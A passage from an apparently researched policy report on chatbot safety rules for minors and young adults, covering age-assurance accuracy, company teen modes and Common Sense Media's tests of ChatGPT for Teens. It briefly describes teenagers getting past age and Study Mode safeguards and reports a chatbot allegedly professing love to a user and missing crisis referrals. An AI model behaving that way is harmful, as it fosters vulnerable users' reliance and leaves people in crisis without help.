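Nearly all of these reasons apply equally to a 20-year-old. Engagement is as profitable at 20 as at 16, and companies can withdraw a promise to adults just as easily. The only reason that depends on age is the group's argument that memory and human-like personalities exploit young people's developmental vulnerabilities. Even that argument does not support a sharp line at 18, because resistance to peer influence has nearly levelled off by then, while the risk of a first psychotic episode is close to its peak. The stronger reasons for stopping at 18 are political and constitutional.

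Adam's Law already contains something close to a duty of care for children. Companies will have to assess the risk of reasonably foreseeable harm and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they find. But families can sue only over the specific protections, such as the crisis protocol and the list of prohibited behaviour, not over a careless risk assessment. Public prosecutors can enforce both the specific protections and the risk assessment requirement.

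### Vagueness, over-blocking and free speech

Opponents say that companies cannot know in advance what a general duty requires. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, criticised a state proposal for a "duty of care" or "duty of loyalty" as vague and undefined in existing case law. The objection has some merit for a new kind of product, since no court has decided what reasonable care requires a chatbot to say to a suicidal adult. But negligence law has always relied on reasonable care, and specific lists can also be vague. "Excessive praise" in Adam's Law is at least as hard to define as "reasonable care". Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by treating a company as careful if it follows a published standard, as long as someone keeps the standard up to date.

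ITIF also warned that companies worried about liability might restrict companions for minors or "potentially all users". Newsom had a similar concern in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have prohibited offering children any companion foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), he reasoned that the bill was so broad it might amount to a ban on children using conversational bots.

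An example with invented numbers shows how over-blocking can happen. Suppose 10,000 young adults mention death to a chatbot in a week and 100 of them are in danger. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 interrupts 590 conversations, 495 of them false alarms. If the company can be sued only for the people it misses, it may make the classifier more sensitive. If the classifier then catches 99 but wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it finds four more people in danger and interrupts 1,485 more people who were writing songs, grieving for a grandparent or asking about a novel.

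How harmful this is depends on the interruption. A gentle question does a grieving student very little harm, while a locked account or a call to the police could do her considerable harm and teach her not to mention the subject again. A well-drafted duty would therefore require a response proportionate to the risk and count needless interruptions as a harm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification, content restrictions and bans. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with. Of the measures Ambrose prefers, only transparency and targeted safeguards could be extended to adults, because parental controls are no use for a 19-year-old.

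The free-speech objection is the hardest to answer. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept on hold the part of a California children's design law that required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. The judges thought this would probably turn companies into censors for the state. A duty of care for chatbots could face the same challenge, particularly if "harm" included the effect of ideas on the user. A duty that covered adults would be even harder to defend. Civil-liberties groups also object to some of the bills for children. Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, opposed a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

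Courts more readily uphold laws that require a company to state plain facts about its product, so the notices in New York's law are fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to prevent false statements, such as a promise of human help that is not coming, would also be easier to defend than a duty to prevent emotional reliance. To protect adults without having to prove that a 19-year-old is like a child, legislators could begin with these narrower duties, add crisis protocols that have to work in long conversations, and require companies to publish test results.

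### What a 19-year-old is owed today

In California, a company that runs a companion chatbot must tell a 19-year-old user that it is not human if she could mistake it for one. The company must also publish a suicide protocol that includes a crisis referral. If a violation injures her, she can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. She can also sue for negligence, defective products and deception, with the same difficulties as other adult plaintiffs. The company does not have to remind her to take a break, limit the chatbot's flattery or stop it from claiming to love her. From July 2027, she may get some of the protections for children if the company chooses not to determine its users' ages.

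In a state without a chatbot law, no statute specifically entitles a young adult to a notice or a crisis referral. She can rely on negligence and product liability as her state's courts apply them, on state and federal laws against deceptive practices, and on the company's own promises. She may still see the notices and referrals that other states require, because running one version nationwide is often simpler for a company. If the company switched them off in her state, she could not sue under California's law.

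In the EU, young adults are entitled to know that they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious, and companies may not use AI to manipulate them or exploit a protected vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. They can complain to a regulator, but the AI Act does not give them a right to compensation. Data-protection law lets them see what a company has stored about them and, in many cases, have it deleted, which no American chatbot law offers. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. Users claiming under these rules would not have to prove that the company was careless. No EU-wide rule requires chatbots to give users a crisis number.

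## Can a service tell whether a user is 17, 19 or 25?

To apply a rule that stops at 18, a company has to know which users are under 18. The methods for finding out, which range from asking for a birthday to checking a passport, are called age assurance. Most can distinguish a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old, but many are often wrong about people close to 18, and these errors affect young adults as well as minors.

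### Asking for a birthday

With self-declaration, the user types a date of birth or ticks a box, and the service accepts the answer without checking it. This method requires a single piece of data and excludes nobody, but it fails whenever a user has a reason to lie. Ofcom reported in 2022 that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over.

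A false birthday can stay in an account for years. If a 12-year-old signed up as an 18-year-old, she would miss every protection for minors. If the company later added protections for people aged 18 to 24, she would lose those at 19, when her account showed an age of 25.

Self-declaration looks weakest when a company offers adults something it wants to keep from children. After OpenAI announced that it would let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that chatbots urgently needed age verification that could work at scale.

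### Predicting age from behaviour

Age prediction infers a user's age from account data and behaviour. A developer typically trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, to find patterns that separate younger users from older ones. The model then gives every other account a probability, such as a 70% chance that the owner is under 18. The company decides how high the probability must be before it treats someone as a minor. A lower threshold identifies more minors but also mistakes more adults for minors.

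In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* listed the main inputs to ChatGPT's age-prediction model as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics people discuss. Such a system might well classify someone who asks for help with algebra every weekday at 5 p.m. as a schoolchild, even if that person is a 19-year-old tutor.

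If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult birthday. The account stays active but has no advertisements and limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults who don't mind the restrictions can usually ignore the prompt. Predictions can change, so someone who has had the adult version for a year can lose it.

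An adult appeals through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

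OpenAI has not published an error rate. The best available figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT every week, so that rate would have put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

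The system may have improved since then. But the rate among 17-year-olds could also be much higher than the 12% average, since they resemble adults more than 13-year-olds do. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested accounts registered to adults in autumn 2026, none moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13.

The opposite mistake puts adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck there and worried about giving up privacy to get out. The number of such adults depends partly on how OpenAI handles doubtful cases. In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version when it was not confident of someone's age, which protects more minors but also restricts adults who are hard to classify.

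Even a low error rate would affect many adults. Suppose a service has 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and its model catches 88% of the minors but wrongly flags 2% of the adults (the 2% is an invented figure). It would flag 88 million minors and 18 million adults, so about one in six flagged accounts would belong to an adult. Many of those adults would probably be in their late teens or early twenties, because their habits are closest to a 17-year-old's.

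### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs only a photograph or a short video. Software finds the face, and a model trained on pictures of people of known age estimates the person's age, for example as 22.4 years. The service then compares the estimate with a threshold. Unlike face recognition, this does not identify the person, and the service can delete the picture immediately.

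The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test of software that estimates age from photographs of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used millions of photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. By August 2025, the results covered 33 algorithms. On the immigration-office photographs, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst.

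Picture quality affects the accuracy of age estimates. Officials took the border photographs with a webcam, and the average error on them rose from 2.2 to 2.6 years for an algorithm from the company Regula and from 3.3 to 4.3 years for one from Yoti. Estimates from a selfie taken in a dim bedroom might be even less accurate.

Some people also look old or young for their age. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on pictures of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. Six of the algorithms consistently overestimated his age by about five years, and the estimates varied from day to day. In a one-minute video of another man, smiling, frowning and talking changed the estimate.

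The accuracy of age estimation differs by sex and place of birth. Among people aged 14 to 30, the average error was 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe and 3.3 years for women born in East Africa, according to *FATE*, a presentation of the NIST results (Hanaoka, 2025). These gaps are narrowing in newer algorithms, according to Biometric Update's article on the May 2026 results, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

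### How a safety margin affects a 19-year-old

To illustrate what errors of this size mean near 18, suppose a service's estimates are normally distributed around each person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The average error would be about 2.4 years, close to that of NIST's better algorithms for people aged 18 to 24. The results do not describe any particular product.

If the service sets its cut-off at 18, someone who has just turned 17 passes when the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is a third of a standard deviation, and about 37% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so about 37% of people who have just turned 17 pass as adults. Because the curve is symmetrical, the service also treats the same share of people who have just turned 19 as minors.

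Companies can let fewer minors through by adding a safety margin. Under "Challenge 25", a common version that British shops use for alcohol, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age another way. A 17-year-old then passes on the estimate alone only if it is at least eight years too high, which happens about 0.4% of the time. But a 19-year-old also needs an estimate at least six years too high to pass this way.

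| True age | Pass with a cut-off at 18 | Pass with a margin at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 63% | 2% |
| 23 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The system estimates that 98% of 19-year-olds and 75% of 23-year-olds are below the threshold of 25, so they must prove their age some other way, while a 40-year-old almost never has to. A check meant to protect minors therefore burdens young adults the most. Greater accuracy would help, but if the company kept the threshold at 25, every 19-year-old would need other proof even with a perfect estimator.

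NIST's measurements show the same pattern, but with more mistakes at the youngest ages. The algorithm that let the fewest minors past a threshold of 25 in August 2025, from the French company Idemia, passed 10.2% of 20-year-olds, 5.7% of 19-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds. The last figure is nearly five times the share in the example, partly because people recorded as 17 are on average about 17 and a half. Hanaoka also warns that errors can be asymmetric, unlike those in a normal curve. Regula's algorithm, which had the lowest average error, passed 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and none of the 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe.

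Biometric Update reported that by May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate on NIST's Challenge 25 measure, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point. This figure and the earlier 1.9% may cover different mixes of ages, so it isn't clear how much the best result had improved.

Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated how many adults would have to take another check at each threshold, assuming equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71. For Idemia's algorithm, raising the threshold from 22 to 25 reduced the weighted rate of minors getting through from 1.5% to 0.3%, but increased the share of adults who had to take another check from 8.5% to 14%. The pass rates for each age imply that people aged 18 to 20, who are about 6% of the adults in this calculation, would be more than a third of those stopped.

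NIST did not test live sessions, in which an app can ask the user to move into better light or take another picture. Adults might therefore pass more often in practice than in NIST's test. Second attempts would also help a 17-year-old pass as an adult, if a different expression can add a year or two to the estimate.

The same people may also fail several checks in a row. If OpenAI places a 19-year-old in the teen version because of her habits, she can appeal with a selfie. If Persona applied a margin like the one in the example, she would nearly always need an identity document as well. OpenAI does not say what threshold Persona uses.

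### Identity documents

In a document check, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth, then usually compares the photo on the document with a live selfie to check that the user is its owner. A genuine document gives an exact date of birth, so the service can tell whether someone is 17, 19 or 25.

Mistakes in ID checks come mostly from forged or borrowed documents, blurred pictures and face-matching errors. The error rate varies by the company doing the check, and OpenAI gives no figure for Persona. ID checks also collect the most sensitive data of any method described here, typically including a full name, a face and a document number. OpenAI lets users cover the document number but not the name, photograph or date of birth.

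### Signals from phones and digital wallets

In California, phones and app stores will send apps an age signal based on the age or birthday that whoever sets up the phone enters. An app that requests the signal receives only an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

The signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device was set up. A parent setting up a child's first phone has less reason to lie than the child does, but a teenager who sets up her own phone can enter any age unless someone checks. She could also borrow her mother's tablet. No one seems to have independently measured how often these signals are wrong.

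A digital wallet can offer stronger proof. A government office or bank checks the user's identity once and puts a digitally signed record on their phone. When a chatbot company asks whether the user is over 18, the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof. This calculation shows that the phone holds a genuine record with an early enough birth date, without revealing the date or anything else in the record. The company checks the proof using the issuer's public key, a published number for checking the issuer's signatures. The issuer does not need to know which service asked.

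In July 2025, the European Commission published a design for an age-verification app intended to let people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. This proof is about as accurate as the original identity check, as long as the phone's owner is the one using it.

### Could a service pick out users aged 18 to 24?

A company that wanted separate rules or model behaviour for young adults would need to tell which users are under 25, as well as which are under 18. The methods vary widely in how well they can do this.

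| Method | What the service or its contractor learns | Could it support a tier for 18 to 24? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birthday, true or false | Yes, for honest users |
| Age prediction | Topics, times and patterns of use | Unproven |
| Facial estimation | A face, at least briefly | Not reliably |
| Identity document | Name, face and exact birthday | Yes |
| App-store signal | One age band | Not while the top band is 18 and over |
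| Digital wallet | A yes or no answer | Yes, if the wallet can also prove whether someone is under 25 |

A face check with the errors in the earlier example would put 61% of 19-year-olds in the tier for ages 18 to 24, 37% with minors and 2% with adults aged 25 or over. It would put even someone aged 21 and a half, in the middle of the tier, in the wrong group about 24% of the time.

A safety margin would only shift the burden to older users. To limit the share of 24-year-olds wrongly placed in the older group to 0.4%, the company would have to set the threshold at 32. Three quarters of 30-year-olds would then have to prove that they were too old for the extra protection.

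Age prediction might work somewhat better for people who mention lectures or a first job, but a 30-year-old doctoral student can keep the same hours and discuss the same subjects as an undergraduate. OpenAI built its model to estimate whether someone is over or under 18 and has published no evidence that the model can do the same for age 25.

A company could use identity documents or digital wallets to tell whether a user is 19 or 25, but it would have to ask 45-year-olds for proof as well, since anyone could otherwise skip the young-adult tier by claiming to be older. Self-declaration is much less intrusive. It could work reasonably well if the tier offered something helpful that users could turn off, because they would have little reason to lie. If the tier removed features that people wanted, a 19-year-old could avoid it by claiming to be 25.

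### Privacy, exclusion and evasion

Checking age with identity documents can expose users to data breaches. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer-support contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about age. The breach therefore put at risk users who had tried to correct a mistake about their age, probably including many young adults.

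Deleting documents promptly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a company received 10,000 documents a day and kept each for seven days, it would hold about 70,000 at any moment. Users also have to trust that the contractor deletes them.

Age prediction avoids collecting documents, but it draws on what people discuss and when, which can be very private if they talk to the service about their relationships or mental health. ChatGPT users can avoid having OpenAI predict their age by verifying with Persona, where that option is available, but they then have to submit an image of their face or a document. They can also write to OpenAI to object.

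Document checks exclude people who have nothing suitable to show. About 21 million American citizens of voting age had no valid driving licence in 2023, according to researchers at the University of Maryland, although many of them would have had another document. Those excluded are likely to include young adults who don't drive or travel, and those who have left home after a quarrel while their parents still hold their passports. Someone in this position can usually keep using the teen version of ChatGPT, but would have no access to a service that bans minors altogether.

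A determined 17-year-old can get around the checks by asking an older brother to take the selfie or by borrowing an adult's account. In 2025, some British users got past Discord's face check by showing the camera a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. NIST's age test does not measure how well systems detect such tricks, and Hanaoka notes that live systems usually need separate software to do so. If only some countries require checks, users can also use a virtual private network to appear to connect from a country that doesn't.

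Developers have answered some of the privacy objections by running facial estimation on the user's phone and sending the service only the result. If the picture never leaves the phone, a breach at the service cannot expose it. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST's test now includes an algorithm from Privately, a Swiss firm that provides such on-device checks. Running the estimate on the phone does not make it more accurate near 18, however, and the service has to make sure nobody has altered the software.

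Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to store pictures or rely on uncertain age estimates. A 19-year-old with a digital wallet can prove her age as quickly as a 40-year-old can, without giving a chatbot company her name. But she needs a compatible phone and, in most cases, an identity document to set up the wallet.

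## What do companies change for younger users, and does it work?

When a company decides that a user is probably a minor, it can refuse service, remove features or change how the model behaves. The seven companies in the table below make different choices, but none appears to have separate rules for people aged 18 to 25. OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules for minors, and an outside group tested ChatGPT before and after a major change to them. Most of the evidence on whether such changes work therefore concerns a general assistant, not a companion app.

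### What each company does at each age

Companies revise these policies often. Apart from OpenAI's, most of those in the table date from 2025 or early 2026.

| Company and product | Minimum age | What changes for minors | Alerts or reports to others | Offered to adults at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | 13 | No romantic language or claimed feelings; less sensitive content; study tools | Alerts to linked parents in some high-risk situations | Crisis referral, break suggestions, optional trusted contact |
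| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in Europe | No open-ended chat since November 2025; guided stories instead | Weekly activity report to a linked parent | Crisis referral |
| Meta: Meta AI and AI characters | 13 | Access to AI characters paused in January 2026; assistant avoids romance and self-harm | Parental supervision of Meta AI | Crisis referral |
| Google: Gemini | 13, or younger with a parent's permission | Stricter content filters; limits on acting as a companion | Notice to parents when a child under 13 first uses it | Crisis referral |
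| xAI: Grok | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | Optional Kids Mode | None known | No dedicated feature known |
| Luka: Replika | 18 | No access | None known | Crisis resources in the app |
| Anthropic: Claude | 18 | No access; Anthropic closes accounts it finds to be minors' | None known | Banner with crisis services |

Character.AI made the most drastic change, because it banned minors from open-ended conversation, its main product. The company no longer has to make hours of conversation safe for a 15-year-old, but the age check is now the main safeguard. If the company mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, that user gets the full adult version.

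Anthropic excludes minors from Claude even though it is a general assistant, which keeps a 17-year-old from becoming attached to it but also from getting its help with chemistry. Meta has moved towards supervision, announcing a feature that lets parents monitor how their teenagers use Meta AI before OpenAI launched its teen version, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety controls*. xAI leaves more to families, who have to turn on Grok's Kids Mode themselves. Common Sense Media tested Grok in January 2026 and reported that harmful material got through even in that mode.

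### How ChatGPT for Teens changes the same model

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, uses the same model as the adult version. Suppose a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old each ask ChatGPT to be their girlfriend for the evening. For the 17-year-old, OpenAI's software can add an instruction to follow the Under-18 Principles, a section of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Classifiers check for subjects such as self-harm, and the interface may suggest a break. The model receives the 19-year-old's request without the under-18 instruction.

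The Model Spec ranks instructions by who can override them. Many rules about style are only guidelines, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits ChatGPT to swear. OpenAI can set age-based rules at a higher level, where neither users nor outside developers can override them. A 17-year-old should therefore not be able to lift the ban on romance by arguing with the model.

This design lets OpenAI change the teen version without training a new model. But a short instruction then has to counteract habits the model learned in training, such as warmth and agreement, which may be one reason the rules don't always hold. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the rulebook as a target, not a description of current behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI reorganised the rulebook around five values in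 October 2026 and admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### OpenAI's rules for minors and adults

OpenAI published the Under-18 Principles in December 2025 and tightened them for the August launch. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI commits to treating teenagers "like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. The adult rules are described below as they stood in late 2025, before the October 2026 reorganisation.

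OpenAI's original rules for minors prohibited immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy, CDO Magazine reported. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the updated rules exclude romantic language altogether. Adults, including 19-year-olds, can ask ChatGPT to play a romantic partner within limits on explicit content. But a rule OpenAI added in October 2025 for users of all ages tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance, so the character isn't supposed to discourage a user from seeing friends.

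The rules on feelings differ more subtly. With a minor, the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body, which would presumably rule out describing a hug. With an adult, it should treat machine consciousness as an unsettled question, though the adult can ask for a fictional character who has feelings. The "i love you" messages that Zane Shamblin's parents allege would plainly violate the current teen rules. They might also violate the adult rules, depending largely on whether he had asked for such a character and whether the messages encouraged him to rely on it.

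OpenAI says ChatGPT should not take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay with minors, even if nothing graphic happens. A 16-year-old can presumably still get help writing a short story about a sword fight, but ChatGPT shouldn't act out the fight with them. Adults can do both, although OpenAI restricts explicit sexual content for them too.

OpenAI's rules vary least by age on self-harm. The model must not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania in anyone, and it should refuse to give instructions for suicide. With minors, it should also avoid helping them hide unsafe behaviour, even when the request is presented as fiction. With adults, it must balance safety with helpfulness and the user's autonomy, according to OpenAI's *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, a page for parents that circulates in an unofficial copy. A 19-year-old novelist could therefore get help with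 a darker scene than a 17-year-old.

OpenAI's rules for minors treat body image and disordered eating as a separate high-risk category. The model should take extra care with both and avoid promoting extreme beauty ideals. For adults, OpenAI relies mainly on its general rules against self-harm and dangerous advice. The stricter rule ends at 18, when the risk of developing an eating disorder is still high.

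### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and reran the same prompts on the same kinds of account. It tested more than 4,000 prompts in all. On October 7 it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version until it was safe.

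The Institute also rated ChatGPT against eight principles. It gave ChatGPT the worst rating for keeping young people safe and for putting people first, "high risk" for four others, including support for human connection, and "moderate risk" for fairness and trustworthiness.

Some protections held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally withheld instructions for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*. These are the easier cases because the problem is clear from the request itself.

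ChatGPT did worse at recognising when a teenager needed help. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers considered warranted across several mental health conditions. The Institute also expects products to reach 95% on five "Red Lines" for severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. If 1,000 teenagers each needed one referral, a miss rate of 26% would leave 260 without one, compared with 50 at 95% reliability.

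Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, in some cases for up to an hour, without triggering a parental alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute suspects that the system responds to a user's accumulated history instead of the seriousness of what the user has just said. If so, it would be slowest to warn the parents of a teenager in a sudden crisis.

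Despite the new rules, ChatGPT also kept talking like a friend when testers treated it like a person. Teenagers could skip the tutoring in Study Mode by choosing "Show me the answer". They could also delete a tag from the message box to leave Study Mode during hours their parents had set. No account registered with an adult age switched to teen mode, even when a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

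The Institute reports that some protections became worse after the launch. The teen mode may not be the cause, because OpenAI updates its models frequently and a change over the summer could have affected all users. Running the same prompts on adult accounts at the same two times would separate the two effects. If referrals had declined equally on adult accounts, the cause would probably be the underlying model.

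Press coverage sometimes overstated the findings. The headline of KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* says a watchdog found that "most don't work", but the Institute wrote in its own summary that some held up and others failed.

### OpenAI's objections and the Institute's funding

OpenAI disputes the results. It told Axios that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and that much of the alert testing happened before the linking had finished. That would explain why older accounts produced alerts and new ones didn't, but so would the Institute's suspicion about accumulated history. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by making an explicit statement about suicide on an account that has been linked for a week and used only for homework. An alert would favor OpenAI's explanation. Under either explanation, a parent who links the accounts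 after a frightening conversation could be without alerts that night.

OpenAI says it deliberately predicts age from several signals instead of simply accepting the age a user gives, and can take up to two weeks to decide. During that time, the user gets some extra protections, but weaker ones than in the teen version. The Institute tested repeatedly "over many days", so it may have stopped before some accounts would have switched to the teen version. Caution about a single statement makes sense, because an adult might be joking or quoting a child. Two weeks of weaker protection is harder to justify for someone who has said several times that she is 13.

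OpenAI also says that in its own, much larger data, hotline information displayed to users under 18 increased during the period studied. If this means the number of displays rose, it is compatible with the Institute's finding. Suppose the conversations that warranted a referral rose from 10,000 to 14,000, while the share ChatGPT missed rose from 20% to 27%. The number of referrals would still rise, from 8,000 to 10,220. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would have to publish the share of warranted referrals it made and explain how it decided which were warranted.

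The disagreement over Study Hours is about what the feature is for. OpenAI says that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it deliberately let teenagers leave Study Mode, and that it never intended a parental lock.

The Institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported. The Institute says it keeps full editorial control. Its lowest rating is not what one would expect if OpenAI's funding had made it more lenient. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, and bad results help that campaign.

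Of the two main findings, the one on crisis referrals is more robust than the one on alerts, because a delay in linking accounts would not affect what ChatGPT writes to a teenager. The finding on alerts should be retested with accounts known to have finished linking.

### What happens on an 18th birthday

A teenager whose account has the correct birthday leaves ChatGPT for Teens when she turns 18. OpenAI describes no intermediate stage for 18- and 19-year-olds in its launch post. The chatbot is no longer barred from using romantic language with her or claiming to have feelings, and the content filter she could not turn off no longer applies. Parental alerts are for teen accounts, so her parents can no longer rely on them.

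The protections a user loses when she turns 18 depend on which ones she had as a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents could link their accounts to a teenager's only with her permission, so a teenager who refused had no alerts to lose. Even linked parents could not read her conversations. A user who registered as an adult at 13 and never switched to the teen version may notice no change.

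The change at 18 is greater on services that exclude minors. A student who has just turned 18 can open a Replika account and have a romantic partner there the same afternoon. On Character.AI, she gains access to unlimited conversations that the company considered unsuitable for her the day before. Both companies could make the change more gradual with shorter sessions or more reminders in the first months, but neither seems to have announced plans to do so.

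In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), Elgan calls the teen version an admission that OpenAI can turn off harmful features for adults and chooses not to. The criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI could offer the same software to anyone. But the teen rules also remove things that many adults reasonably want, and restricting those things for teens doesn't prove that they harm adults. Letting adults choose the teen settings would be less contentious. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) describes how adults can verify their age to leave the teen version, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a way for them to opt in.

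### Protections open to adults

Adults on ChatGPT keep some safeguards. ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use, although OpenAI promises this only "in some situations". The model should refuse to give instructions for suicide and show local crisis services instead. It may also encourage a distressed user to contact a professional or someone they trust. These are versions of the protections that teenagers get, and the same underlying model has to recognise distress in both groups. The Institute's finding on missed referrals is therefore a reason to check how reliably adults get these safeguards, though it doesn't measure this.

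The main safeguard created for adults is Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI began to introduce on May 7, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case and aims to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message does not quote the chat.

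ChatGPT's trusted contact feature is available to adults in most countries, but only on personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. A student therefore could not set it up on a university account.

Trusted Contact avoids several problems with alerting parents. A 22-year-old can choose her flatmate instead of her father, see in advance what the flatmate would learn, and remove that contact at any time. The human review should also prevent some false alarms. But the people who most need a contact may have nobody they want to name, and someone who feels well has little reason to look for the setting.

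The alert feature would not have suited all four of the young adults in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Shamblin's last conversation lasted more than four hours, which would have left time for a review and a message if he had named a contact. He was avoiding his family, so the contact might have had to be his roommate. A friend of Alice Carrier tried to visit her on the day she died, and an alert might have made that visit seem more urgent. The feature is designed for cases of self-harm, so it might not have sent an alert for Sam Nelson or Darian DeCruise.

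It's also unclear how well the review would work on a large scale. At the rate OpenAI has estimated, about 1.5 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact, the team would have to review about 15,000 cases a week, or 89 an hour. At ten minutes per case, that would require about 15 reviewers on duty at all times, which is feasible for a company of OpenAI's size. If 20% had a trusted contact, it would require about 300. OpenAI could hire more reviewers or flag only the most serious cases, but flagging fewer cases would leave out some users who expected an alert.

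Other companies' measures for adults consist mostly of crisis referrals. Anthropic, whose users should all be adults, said in December 2025 that it uses a classifier to detect when someone may be at risk and then shows a banner with local services. In its own tests, its newest models at that point responded appropriately to single messages showing a clear risk more than 98% of the time. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for one model and 78% for another. Anthropic has since replaced those models.

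### Testing what young adults receive

No published independent test appears to have compared a chatbot's replies to users aged 18 to 25 with its replies to younger or older people. The Institute's prompts came from accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI has begun to publish test results for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The results cover subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, but OpenAI announced no equivalent for young adults in the launch post.

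Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could register accounts as 17, 19 and 35, send each the same conversations about suicidal thoughts, eating and romantic attachment, and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing the account's age. If ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals for the 17-year-old's account and 36% for the 19-year-old's, about 400 conversations per age group would usually be enough to show that the difference was not due to chance. Three groups would need 1,200 conversations, far fewer than the Institute's 4,000 prompts.

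A test of whether a chatbot treats younger users differently should cover both the registered birthday and what the user says. OpenAI's formal rules treat 19-year-olds and 35-year-olds alike, but a model can still respond differently to someone who mentions a first term at university. Constantin reports that the October 2026 rulebook includes new guidance on using context such as past chats and memories. A 19-year-old might therefore already get different replies than a 35-year-old would.

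## Should a model behave differently with users of 16, 19 and 35?

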